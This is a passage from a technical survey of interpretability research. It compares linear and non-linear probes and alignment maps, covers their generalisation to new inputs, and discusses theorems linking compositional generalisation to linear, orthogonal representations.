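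Park and colleagues' theory implied that reading a concept and changing it generally require different vectors. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) confirms this in practice. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for probing differed from the best direction for steering in 59 of the 60 combinations tested. When directions were transferred from one model to another, probes kept most of their accuracy, but steering lost a larger share of its effect in most pairs of models. Some of that loss may come from the maps between the models. Even so, a probe's success on new inputs can't replace a test by intervention, which Huang and colleagues' study includes but most work on probes lacks.

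## Whether linear maps carry over to new inputs better than non-linear ones

Huang and colleagues did not compare their linear maps with non-linear ones. In an appendix to their paper on unrestricted maps, Sutter and colleagues used interventions to test both kinds on new inputs, and the linear maps did no better than the non-linear ones.

### New names

Their main experiments on Pythia used test sentences that reused names from the sentences used to fit the map. For the appendix, they used only names that had not appeared in those fitting sentences. They fitted linear maps and RevNets to layer 12 of the 410-million-parameter model, once with its trained weights and once with random ones.

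On the trained model, the RevNet's IIA was perfect for the new names, and Sutter and colleagues describe the linear map's as "reasonably high". On the random model, neither kind of map worked for the new names, even though RevNets had reached 100% there on familiar names. The RevNet's failure was therefore confined to the random model, but the paper's discussion section says only that the learned map fails on new names, so a reader could easily conclude that non-linear maps fail on them in general.

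The linear map's score on the trained model may have dropped only a little with the new names, since it was close to perfect but not perfect with familiar ones. Its lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it carried over less well.

The two models may differ because, with random weights, the activations for one name are unrelated to those for another. The map has to learn separately which activations make the model output each name, and it can't do that for names that weren't in its training data. A trained model already has a general way of answering with a name from the sentence, so the map only has to change which of the two names the model outputs.

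The new names therefore exposed a map that had performed the computation itself, which the restriction to linear maps is meant to prevent. A researcher who always tested on inputs like these might be able to allow non-linear maps. But the test covered only one task, one algorithm and a mild change of input. On the task with three pairs of objects, RevNets had fitted the wrong algorithm to networks whose algorithm was known. Sutter and colleagues did not test whether those maps would also fit new inputs.

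### The fit over the course of training

They also followed Pythia-410M through its training. An eight-layer RevNet fit almost perfectly at every point, so its score doesn't show when the model learned the task. The linear map's IIA started low, rose roughly along with the model's accuracy, and came close to perfect only at the end.

Smaller RevNets fell in between. A four-layer RevNet did nearly as well as the eight-layer one, except for a dip at step 1,000, when the model may have been predicting from word frequencies and making little use of the rest of the sentence. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score later in training.

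Sutter and colleagues say that the result inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, since it suggests that the linear map was measuring something real about the model, but they admit that they "cannot make this intuition formal". They also point out that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy. The algorithm always gives the right name. One wouldn't expect a map that only exposed the model's computation to agree with the algorithm more often than the model gets the answer right, so the linear map, too, may have learned part of the task.

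Another problem with the intuition is that any map too weak to solve the task alone, linear or not, will do better as the model improves. The one- and two-layer RevNets also improved with training.

The linear map's IIA also does not always follow the network's ability. In networks that learned the three-pair task without any planted algorithm, Sutter and colleagues tracked an algorithm that starts by checking whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two pairs both match. In the last two layers, the linear map's IIA for this algorithm rose early in training and then fell, although the finished networks got every answer right. RevNets kept fitting the algorithm almost perfectly. One explanation they offer is that the networks first stored the results of these checks in a simple form and later in a form that only a RevNet could find. If so, a researcher who looked only at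 the linear map's IIA would have wrongly concluded that the networks were abandoning the algorithm.

### The older dispute about probes

Researchers debated the same trade-off in 2019 and 2020, when they were asking how powerful a probe should be. The usual alternative to a linear probe was an MLP, a small network with one or more layers of non-linear neurons. Three proposals from that period still influence the discussion.

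Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a task that has no meaning. If the real task is to label parts of speech, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that *cat* might always be 7 and *run* always 3. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which. They defined

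selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a linear probe scores 95% on the real task and 70% on the control task, while an MLP scores 96% and 92%. The MLP is slightly more accurate, but its selectivity is 4 points, compared with 25 for the linear probe, so memorisation could account for much more of its success.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, asked how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits a first batch of labels in full. Both sides train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to shorten the next one, then retrain and continue. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so

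description length = bits for the first batch + the sum of −log₂ p over all later labels

Sending 1,000 yes-or-no labels in full takes 1,000 bits. If a probe needs 100 labels before it gives each right answer a probability of 0.9, the total is 100 + 900 × 0.152, or about 237 bits. For a probe that needs 500 labels to reach the same level, the total is about 576 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first learns the feature from fewer labels.

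Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, plotted the accuracy of many probes against their complexity instead of choosing a single probe. They kept each probe that was more accurate than every simpler one. If probes of complexity 1, 2 and 3 are 80%, 90% and 88% accurate, the third is discarded because the second is both simpler and more accurate. The remaining probes form a curve for each network, and researchers can compare two networks' curves without deciding how much complexity is acceptable.

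All three measures normally use one kind of data. Description length comes closest to measuring generalisation, because a probe scores better if it learns from few examples, but the later batches come from the same dataset as the first. A probe could do well on all three measures by relying on a property that happens to correlate with the intended one in that dataset.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) used control tasks to compare linear probes and MLPs trained to recover a word's dictionary form and its inflection from language models. In English, the MLPs were mostly about as selective as the linear probes or less so, even in some cases where the MLPs were more accurate. Among the other five languages, the MLPs were clearly more selective only in Turkish, and only for several families of models. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts applied the idea of control tasks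 to interventions in 2024.

More recent work has also changed the question from how complex a probe may be to which kinds of non-linear probe are reasonable. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes that a change of coordinates should not take a probe outside its family, so if p(h) is allowed, p(Ah + b) must be allowed for every invertible matrix A and vector b. Linear probes pass this test, as do probes that may use every square and product of the activations. Probes that may use squares but not products fail, because a change of coordinates can turn h₁² into (h₁ + h₂)², which contains the product 2h₁h₂. The rule alone doesn't limit complexity, because MLPs of any fixed size can absorb A and b into their first layer and so also pass.

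The older measures did not test how well a probe performs on new inputs. Kutluozen and colleagues include this among their tests, but they tried only linear probes.

### Probes for factual errors

Several recent studies compare linear and non-linear probes. The two often perform about equally well on inputs similar to their training data. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) trained both kinds to detect false statements by three language models on three datasets. The average AUC-ROC was 0.952 for both MLPs and logistic regression, a linear method, and the two never differed by more than 0.002.

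Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found a larger difference and tested whether it carried over. They trained probes on three small language models' answers to TriviaQA, then applied them unchanged to two other sets of factual questions, including PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects. The table compares the AUC-ROC of their MLPs with that of the linear probe that did best on TriviaQA.

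| Model | Probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | MLP | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| | Linear | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MLP | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| | Linear | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | MLP | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| | Linear | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The MLP did better in five of the six tests on new datasets, but the linear probes' scores fell less, so its average lead shrank from about 0.07 on TriviaQA to 0.05 on HaluEval and 0.03 on PopQA. The exception was Qwen on PopQA. The simplest linear probe, which uses only the difference between the average activations of the two classes, scored 0.67 there, although it had been barely above chance on TriviaQA. The labels may partly explain this result, because the models often asked for clarification on PopQA and the scoring counted that as a wrong answer.

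The MLPs' lead may also come from the way Bhandari and colleagues set up the task. To stop probes from relying on clues such as the length of an answer, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was right. The correct output is "yes" when a right answer is followed by "True" or a wrong one by "False", which is the XNOR of two features, the correctness of the answer and the added word. As with the disc colours in Othello, a linear probe will fail unless the model has already combined the two features, even if the model encodes correctness along a single direction. An MLP can combine them itself. So the results don't establish their conclusion that a single direction misses part of the model's information about whether it is right. A fairer test would train linear probes and MLPs on ordinary right-or-wrong labels and test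 them on a different dataset.

Their labels made the MLPs carry over better. On Gemma, an MLP trained on ordinary labels scored 0.77 on TriviaQA and 0.54 on PopQA, while the MLP in the table scored 0.76 and 0.65. The gap between these two MLPs on PopQA is slightly larger than the gap between the table's MLP and the linear probe, though the two MLPs also used activations from different words. The change of inputs was fairly mild. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* found that even linear probes carried over among TriviaQA and two other sets of factual questions.

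### When the model changes

Other comparisons keep the task and change the language model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes activations by their similarity to a set of reference points, so that a probe for harmful text trained on one model can be used on another. MLPs did slightly worse than linear probes on the original model and much worse on new ones, partly because the MLPs normalised the new models' activations with the original model's averages and scales. Using each new model's own statistics helped a great deal, but at low false-alarm rates the MLPs still caught fewer harmful texts than the linear probes.

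*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that linear safety probes carried over no better than MLPs to updated versions of the same model. Its measure of excess false alarms reached 2 or more in eight of nine cases for linear probes and in seven for MLPs. The MLPs' AUC-ROC barely changed, and resetting the threshold solved the problem for both kinds of probe in all nine cases.

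Linear probes have one advantage that doesn't come from having few parameters. If a new model or a new kind of input adds the same vector s to all the activations, a linear probe still ranks them in the same order, because every score changes by the same amount, from w · h to w · h + w · s. A probe that squares this score is hardly more complex, but the same shift can reverse its ranking. For example, scores of −1 and 2 have squares of 1 and 4. If the shift lowers both scores by 2, they become −3 and 0, with squares of 9 and 0.

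When an interchange intervention uses a linear map, the vector it adds to the base depends only on the difference between source and base. A shift common to both therefore cancels out, which generally doesn't happen with a non-linear map. This gives linear maps some protection on new inputs, but not if those inputs change the direction that encodes the feature. It also helps little when the base is familiar and only the source is new, as in Huang and colleagues' method, because the shift is then in the source alone and doesn't cancel.

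### Entries to a benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) lets researchers submit methods for finding causal variables and scores them by IIA on hidden test data. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report on a competition based on MIB in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Only one team entered the track for finding causal variables, and it submitted two variants of DAS. The first passed the rotated coordinates through tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. The second also added an MLP.

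Both variants beat ordinary DAS on facts about cities in Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over layers, IIA rose from 58% to 70% for a city's country and from 63% to 72% for its language. For its continent, IIA rose from 75% to 84% with one variant and 83% with the other. On the carry digit, the tanh variant scored 53% and DAS scored 54%. The more complex variant was rarely better than the simpler one.

Arad and colleagues present these scores as gains for non-linear methods, and they ask for more controls to check that the maps had not learned the variables themselves. But they also say that the MLP variant applied its non-linear step only during training. If so, the swaps used to score it went through a rotation, and the non-linearity only helped the team find a better one. That would be evidence that ordinary DAS often misses the best rotation, but it would not show whether non-linear maps carry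 over to new inputs.

The benchmark could have provided a second test, because its hidden sentences for the task of naming the recipient contain names and objects that do not appear in the public data. But nobody in the causal-variable track submitted a method for that task.

### Linearity or low complexity

The results don't show a consistent advantage for linear maps, and where linear maps do better, their low complexity might explain it as well as their linearity does. In Pythia, the fit changed gradually from the linear map through the small RevNets to the large ones, with no obvious break between linear and non-linear maps.

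Requiring a linear map and looking for the smallest RevNet that fits can also lead researchers to choose different algorithms for the same network. In the networks trained on the three-pair task without a planted algorithm, linear maps gave higher IIA for the algorithm that first checks the middle pair than for the one that combines neighbouring pairs. Single-layer RevNets reversed this order in the second layer. They fitted the algorithm that combines neighbouring pairs almost perfectly with a hidden size of only four, but did not fit the other algorithm perfectly at any size.

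There is also more than one way to make a probe simpler, and some can remove information it needs for new inputs. Bhandari and colleagues reduced Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations to the directions of greatest variation on TriviaQA, then retrained their MLP. With 64 directions, the MLP kept 95% of its advantage over guessing on HaluEval but only 56% on PopQA. With 16, it no longer beat chance on PopQA. Activations may vary little on ordinary trivia along the directions that matter for obscure subjects. By contrast, a similar limit had helped linear probes for deception carry over to new inputs.

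To separate linearity from low complexity, a researcher would have to vary them independently, for example with these four kinds of map:

| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A rotation that swaps a few coordinates | Any invertible matrix, swapping half of the coordinates |
| Non-linear | The same rotation followed by one simple bend | A RevNet with many layers |

The bend could replace the coordinates (x, y) with (x, y − cx²), which is easy to undo and adds only one number, c, for the map to learn. The researcher would fit all four maps to the same familiar inputs, freeze them, and compare how much IIA each loses on new names, languages or formats. If linearity helps a map carry over, the linear maps in the top row should lose less than the non-linear maps in the bottom row. If low complexity helps, the simpler maps in the left column should lose less than the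 more complex maps in the right column.

Fitting each map to an untrained network would be a better way to match the maps for complexity than counting their parameters. Maps with similar scores on this control task would be treated as equally complex. The test would also need a rival algorithm that the network is known not to use. Otherwise a map could succeed by computing a variable that the network itself does not compute, as happened with the carry digit in *Parasite Features*.

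Suppose the rotation carried over to new inputs better than the bent map. Linear maps might carry over better in general, perhaps because they cancel shifts, or the network might have encoded this variable linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard's argument requires the second explanation. To tell the two apart, a researcher could plant a variable in a form known to be curved. Sutter and colleagues planted their algorithms by fixing the alignment map and training the network until it responded correctly to swaps made through that map. They used the identity map, but the same method should work with a fixed bent map. If the rotation still carried over better in that network, the advantage would come from linearity itself. If the bent map did better, the advantage would come from matching the network's encoding, and linear maps would be preferable only where encodings are linear.

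## Whether handling new combinations requires linear encoding

Suppose maps carry over because they match the network's encoding. If networks that handle new inputs well also have to encode features linearly, then linear maps should work on all of them. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove a version of this linear encoding requirement for one kind of new input, a new combination of familiar features. For example, a vision model may have trained on many pictures of cats and many of pink things, but none of a pink cat. The paper presents the linear structure that researchers often find in networks as a necessary consequence of handling such combinations.

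### Learning from three of four combinations

Suppose images vary in two yes-or-no features, c₁ and c₂, and a network encodes each image as two numbers, z₁ and z₂. A researcher trains a linear readout (a linear classifier applied to the network's activations) to predict c₂. The training images cover the combinations (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), but not (1, 1).

If the network's code is (c₁, c₂), training gives the readout "c₂ is 1 if z₂ > 0.5", which is also right for the fourth combination. If the code is instead (c₁, c₁ XOR c₂), where XOR is 1 if its two inputs differ, training gives the readout "c₂ is 1 if z₂ − z₁ > 0.5".

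| Features (c₁, c₂) | Code (z₁, z₂) | z₂ − z₁ | Predicted c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), not in training | (1, 0) | −1 | 0, which is wrong |

This readout separates the three training cases by the widest possible margin. The code still determines c₂, but c₂ is now the XOR of z₁ and z₂, so no other linear readout could get all four cases right either.

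### Three requirements

Uselis and colleagues ask what a network's activations must look like for linear readouts to handle every combination. They set three requirements:

- **Divisibility:** for every combination of features, some point in activation space makes the readout predict that combination.
- **Transferability:** a readout trained on any allowed set of combinations is right about all combinations.
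- **Stability:** readouts trained on different allowed sets give the same probabilities.

Transferability implies divisibility, which alone limits the number of features a representation can hold, because reading k features linearly takes at least k dimensions. For example, three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three yes-or-no features have eight combinations, so at least one combination has no region.

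The theorem concerns k yes-or-no features and linear readouts trained by gradient descent with the usual classification loss, cross-entropy. If all three requirements hold, the activations for a combination must be a sum with one part per feature:

z = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_k(c_k)

Uselis and colleagues call this linear factorisation. With ten binary features, 20 vectors would determine the activations for all 1,024 combinations. The vector that changes one feature, uᵢ(1) − uᵢ(0), must also be at right angles to the vector that changes any other.

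The theorem covers two ways of choosing the training sets. In the first, a researcher may train on any set containing one more than half of the combinations, which is 513 for ten features. In the second, the researcher picks one combination and adds every combination that differs from it in a single feature, which gives 11 for ten features. For two features, both methods give three of the four combinations.

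The converse also holds. If the activations are sums of this kind, with the differences at right angles, a readout trained on any allowed set will classify every combination correctly. The training set only needs to include one pair of combinations that differ only in the predicted feature, because no other pair with different values of that feature is closer together. The combinations form 2ᵏ⁻¹ such pairs for each feature, so any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations contains both members of at least one pair.

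### Why the parts must add up

The proof uses the fact that gradient descent turns a classifier's weights towards the direction with the widest margin, which Jiang and colleagues also use in their account of word vectors. Uselis and colleagues write out the proof for the smaller training sets.

Only one combination in the training set differs from the starting combination in feature i, so it is alone on its side of the boundary for that feature's readout and must lie exactly on the margin. We can scale the readout so that the margins are at scores of +1 and −1. Every combination is alone on its side in some allowed training set, and stability makes the readout the same for all of these sets. The readout therefore gives every combination a score of exactly +1 or −1, whatever its other features are.

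When the margin is as wide as possible, the weight vector wᵢ lies along the shortest line from the lone combination to the region spanned by the others. Uselis and colleagues show that this line must end at the combination that differs only in feature i. If it ended at a mixture that included combinations with another feature changed, the mixture's score for that other feature would shift away from +1 or −1. They compare two neighbouring training sets to show that these shifts must add up to zero. No shift can be negative, so each must be zero.

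Changing feature i from 0 to 1 therefore always moves the activations by the same vector, 2wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖², so the features' contributions add together. Changing feature j doesn't affect the score for feature i, so wᵢ and wⱼ must be at right angles.

### How close to linear a code has to be

Stability does much of the work in this proof, and it is also the least realistic requirement. Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice. Getting every new combination right doesn't require exact linearity. This is easy to check by adding a third number to the first code:

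z = (c₁, c₂, a × (c₁ XOR c₂))

When a is 0, the code is linear. As a grows, the direction in which the activations move when c₂ changes depends more on c₁. If we train on three combinations and choose the readout with the widest margin, it classifies the fourth correctly whenever a is below about 0.71, whichever combination we leave out. At a = 0.5, transferability therefore holds even though the activations are not a sum of parts. Stability fails, however, because the readout's tilt depends on which combination is missing.

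At a = 1, the readout "z₂ > 0.5" would still be right for all four combinations, but training on the same three as before gives "−z₁ + 2z₂ + z₃ > 1.5", which is wrong for (1, 1). So even if a linear probe can read a feature when trained on every combination, one trained on only some of them may not work on the rest. *Beyond Decodability* reports this problem in vision models trained from scratch, whose features were often linearly decodable but lacked the linear structure needed for new combinations. Uselis and colleagues also construct codes that linear readouts classify perfectly, even though a sum of parts accounts for as little as 32% of the variation.

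### Measures from neuroscience

Neuroscientists had already developed ways to measure how well a code supports new combinations. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in monkeys that had learned whether to hold or release a button after each of four pictures. The rules for all four pictures switched from time to time without warning. After seeing one or more pictures under the new rules, the monkeys did better than chance on pictures they had not yet seen under those rules. They had apparently worked out which set of rules, or context, applied.

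Bernardi and colleagues measured cross-condition generalisation performance to find out whether the neurons encoded context in a form that could support such inferences. They trained a linear decoder under some conditions and tested it under others. For example, a decoder might learn to tell the two contexts apart on trials that lead to a reward, then be tested on trials that don't. If each condition produces an unrelated pattern of activity, a decoder trained on all the conditions can still identify the context on new trials, but a decoder tested on conditions it wasn't trained on does no better than chance.

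They also used the parallelism score, which is the cosine of the angle between the directions that encode a variable under different conditions. This is the cosine of θ in the earlier example, where θ was the angle between the square-to-circle directions for red and blue shapes. *How are linear representations learned?* shows how it affects a probe's errors. If the scores of the blue shapes are roughly normally distributed, the share of errors for a probe trained on red shapes is about

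Φ(−s × parallelism score)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is half the distance between the blue averages, divided by the spread of the scores. When s is 2, the probe is wrong about 2% of the time at a parallelism score of 1, 16% at 0.5 and 50% at 0.

For the codes above, the parallelism score for c₂ compares the direction in which changing c₂ moves the code when c₁ is 0 with the direction when c₁ is 1.

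| Code | Parallelism score for c₂ | Prediction for the fourth combination |
|---|---|---|
| (c₁, c₂) | 1 | Right |
| (c₁, c₂, 0.5 × XOR) | 0.6 | Right |
| (c₁, c₂, XOR) | 0 | Wrong |
| (c₁, XOR) | −1 | Wrong |

Unlike the perfectly linear code (c₁, c₂), the code in the second row lets a linear readout compute c₁ XOR c₂. Bernardi and colleagues describe such codes as distorted squares. They measured a code's flexibility by testing how well a linear decoder could learn each of the 35 ways to split the task's eight conditions into two equal groups.

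In the hippocampus and both recorded parts of the prefrontal cortex, the neurons encoded several variables in a form that carried over to other conditions but still allowed a linear decoder to learn many of the splits. The arrangement also changed with the monkeys' performance. If the same trade-off applies to artificial networks, a network that generalises well might benefit from an encoding that isn't perfectly linear.

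### Tests on vision models

Uselis and colleagues looked for linear factorisation in three groups of pretrained vision models: CLIP and SigLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO models, which learn from images alone. They used three collections of images in which features vary independently. One, dSprites, has 180,000 combinations of shape, colour, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position.

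To find the part for each feature value, such as "red", they averaged the activations for all images with that value, after subtracting the overall average. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* had earlier approximated the embeddings of vision-language models with combinations of "ideal words". For each image they then added up the parts for its features and measured how close the sum came to the real activations:

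R² = 1 − (squared error of the sums) / (squared error of always using the overall average)

For dSprites, this means approximating 180,000 sets of activations with sums of 49 vectors. Before calculating R², they kept only the directions used by the features' linear probes and rescaled the activations to have equal variance in every direction.

The trained models' R² was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and on each collection it was higher than that of a CLIP-type model with random weights, which scored 0.12 to 0.42. A score in the trained models' range would mean little without that comparison, because in an artificial example by Uselis and colleagues, R² was 0.564 after rescaling even though the activations contained no information about one of two features. They accept that current models only partly have the structure in their theorem.

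The directions for different features also overlapped little. Their average absolute cosine was between 0.09 and 0.12, compared with 0.32 for the random model. Training had evidently separated the features, but random directions in 768 dimensions would average only about 0.03.

To measure how well the models supported new combinations, Uselis and colleagues trained a linear probe for each feature on 10% of the combinations and tested it on combinations left out of training. On all three collections, models with a higher R² had more accurate probes, and the random model was worst on both measures. The pattern held for training sets of 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, though it flattened where the probes were already almost perfect. The researchers show the relation in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficient in the text. The abstract of a related version, *Necessary Conditions for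 Compositional Generalization of Embedding Models*, calls it a "tight correlation".

These tests showed that a probe trained by the researchers generalised, but not that the network did. The combinations were new to the probe, but some of them may have appeared in the model's pretraining data. The main results are therefore more relevant to the claim about maps than to the claim about networks. They also don't compare linear probes with non-linear ones.

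Uselis and colleagues also ran a test closer to the claim about networks. CLIP-type models can classify an image without a probe, by comparing its activations with the vector for a caption such as "a photo of a cat". Higher R² was again associated with higher accuracy when images were classified this way. The test used two image collections, one of which, ImageNet-AO, pairs objects with adjectives. Both collections were released after the CLIP models and include many unnatural combinations, so the models were unlikely to have learned these combinations from captions during training.

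### How networks learn parallel directions

The theorem describes the activations of a network that meets the requirements, but not how training would produce them. *How are linear representations learned?* works out exactly how training produces them in a simple linear network with two yes-or-no features.

The calculation compares two kinds of variation. One comes from the feature itself, and the other comes from its XOR with the second feature. If ν is the strength of the XOR part divided by the strength of the feature part, then

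parallelism score = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

In the three-number code above, ν is a². The training inputs and the targets that the network must produce each have their own value, ν_in and ν_target. By the end of training, the network's hidden layer reaches

ν_hidden = √(ν_in × ν_target)

If ν_target is 0.04 and the inputs have a parallelism score of 0 (ν_in = 1), the hidden layer ends up with ν_hidden = 0.2 and a parallelism score of 0.67. If the targets simply name each feature, ν_target is 0 and the hidden layer's directions become perfectly parallel, no matter how far from parallel the input directions were.

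If a network starts with very small weights and the XOR part is relatively weak in the data, the directions become almost parallel early in training and stay that way for a long time, even if their parallelism score eventually settles lower. When the targets have a higher parallelism score than the inputs, deeper networks end up with more parallel directions than shallower ones. Small image networks trained on coloured 3D shapes showed the same effects of starting weights and depth.

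Non-linear functions inside a network complicate this. With a smooth S-shaped function, the results stay close to the linear case. With ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the inputs matter more and the targets less. Even when the targets include a separate label for each feature, the directions may not become parallel, and in the extreme case they are opposite.

The paper also proves that, in very wide networks, applying either type of function never makes positively aligned directions more parallel and usually makes them less parallel. The researchers therefore skipped the non-linear function in one block of the language model Gemma 4, just before the activations they studied. The parallelism score rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested, such as the difference between English and Spanish words. Probes carried over at least as well for 17 of the 18,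 but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

### Whether linearity is the cause

In the exactly solved model, the training data include all four combinations, so the network never has to handle a new one. It can still learn perfectly parallel directions. Uselis and colleagues found something similar when they trained sets of activations directly on artificial feature combinations. R² was at least 0.7 in most settings, even though the training didn't reward generalisation. Linear structure can come from the training task alone, so finding it in a network doesn't show that the network needed it to generalise.

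The correlation across models could also have a common cause. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* reports controlled experiments that varied the amount of training data separately from the number of feature combinations it covered. Wider coverage led to both linear structure and better performance on new combinations, while more data alone did not. Because these experiments changed the data, wider coverage might improve performance in some other way and produce linearity as a by-product. This is less likely to be the full explanation, because the converse of the theorem shows that linear structure is enough for a linear readout to succeed.

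The Gemma 4 experiment comes closer to changing linearity directly, since it leaves the model's training and weights unchanged. But skipping a non-linear function also changes other properties of the activations, and the improvement was again in the researchers' probe, not the model's own performance.

### Readouts that are not linear

All of this assumes a linear readout, so much of the conclusion that the encoding is linear comes from that assumption rather than from generalisation. Uselis and colleagues make the assumption because a powerful enough readout could memorise which features go with each set of activations. Any network that gives different inputs different activations would then appear to handle combinations correctly. Unrestricted alignment maps have essentially the same problem, and in both cases a restriction other than linearity might solve it.

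A non-linear readout can still be too restricted to memorise its training cases. Suppose it may only copy z₁, copy z₂ or compute z₁ XOR z₂. With the code (c₁, c₁ XOR c₂), only the XOR fits the three training cases, and it also gets the fourth right. With the code (c₁, c₂), only copying z₂ fits the three, and it too gets the fourth right. A network with this readout could therefore generalise from either code.

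Csordás and colleagues' small recurrent networks are a similar example, this time from training. They used the layered memory to repeat new sequences. This memory was roughly a sum with one part per position, as in the theorem, but the parts shared directions instead of being at right angles, so a single linear readout could not have separated them.

Uselis and colleagues handle non-linear readouts by treating all of a readout's layers except the last as part of the network. Since most classifiers end in a linear step, the theorem then applies to the activations just before that step. It doesn't restrict earlier layers. A network could use the XOR code in one layer and convert it to (c₁, c₂) in the next, and only the later layer's encoding would have to be linear. To extend the conclusion to earlier layers, one would have to assume that each layer reads its features linearly from the one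 before, which again relies on the informal argument that linear readout takes little computation.

The theorem also fits poorly with superposition. Because it requires exact right angles between features, a layer with d neurons could hold at most d features that meet all three requirements. Superposition exceeds this limit by relying on few features being present at a time, whereas the theorem requires the readout to work for every combination, including all the features at once. The supporting evidence from pretrained models also comes entirely from vision.

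Finally, the theorem covers only naming the features of an input, but the network must often compute a causal variable from those features. In *The Impact of Task Structure, Representational Geometry, and Learning Mechanism*, Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that a linear readout trained on fixed representations can only add up contributions from individual components and from groups of components that occurred together in training. Such a model can't decide whether the two objects in a new pair match, because matching isn't a sum of separate contributions from the two objects, and the model has had no chance to learn a contribution for the pair. A network that solves the hierarchical equality task for new pairs must therefore compute sameness before its final readout, and the theorem doesn't determine how it encodes the objects up to that point.
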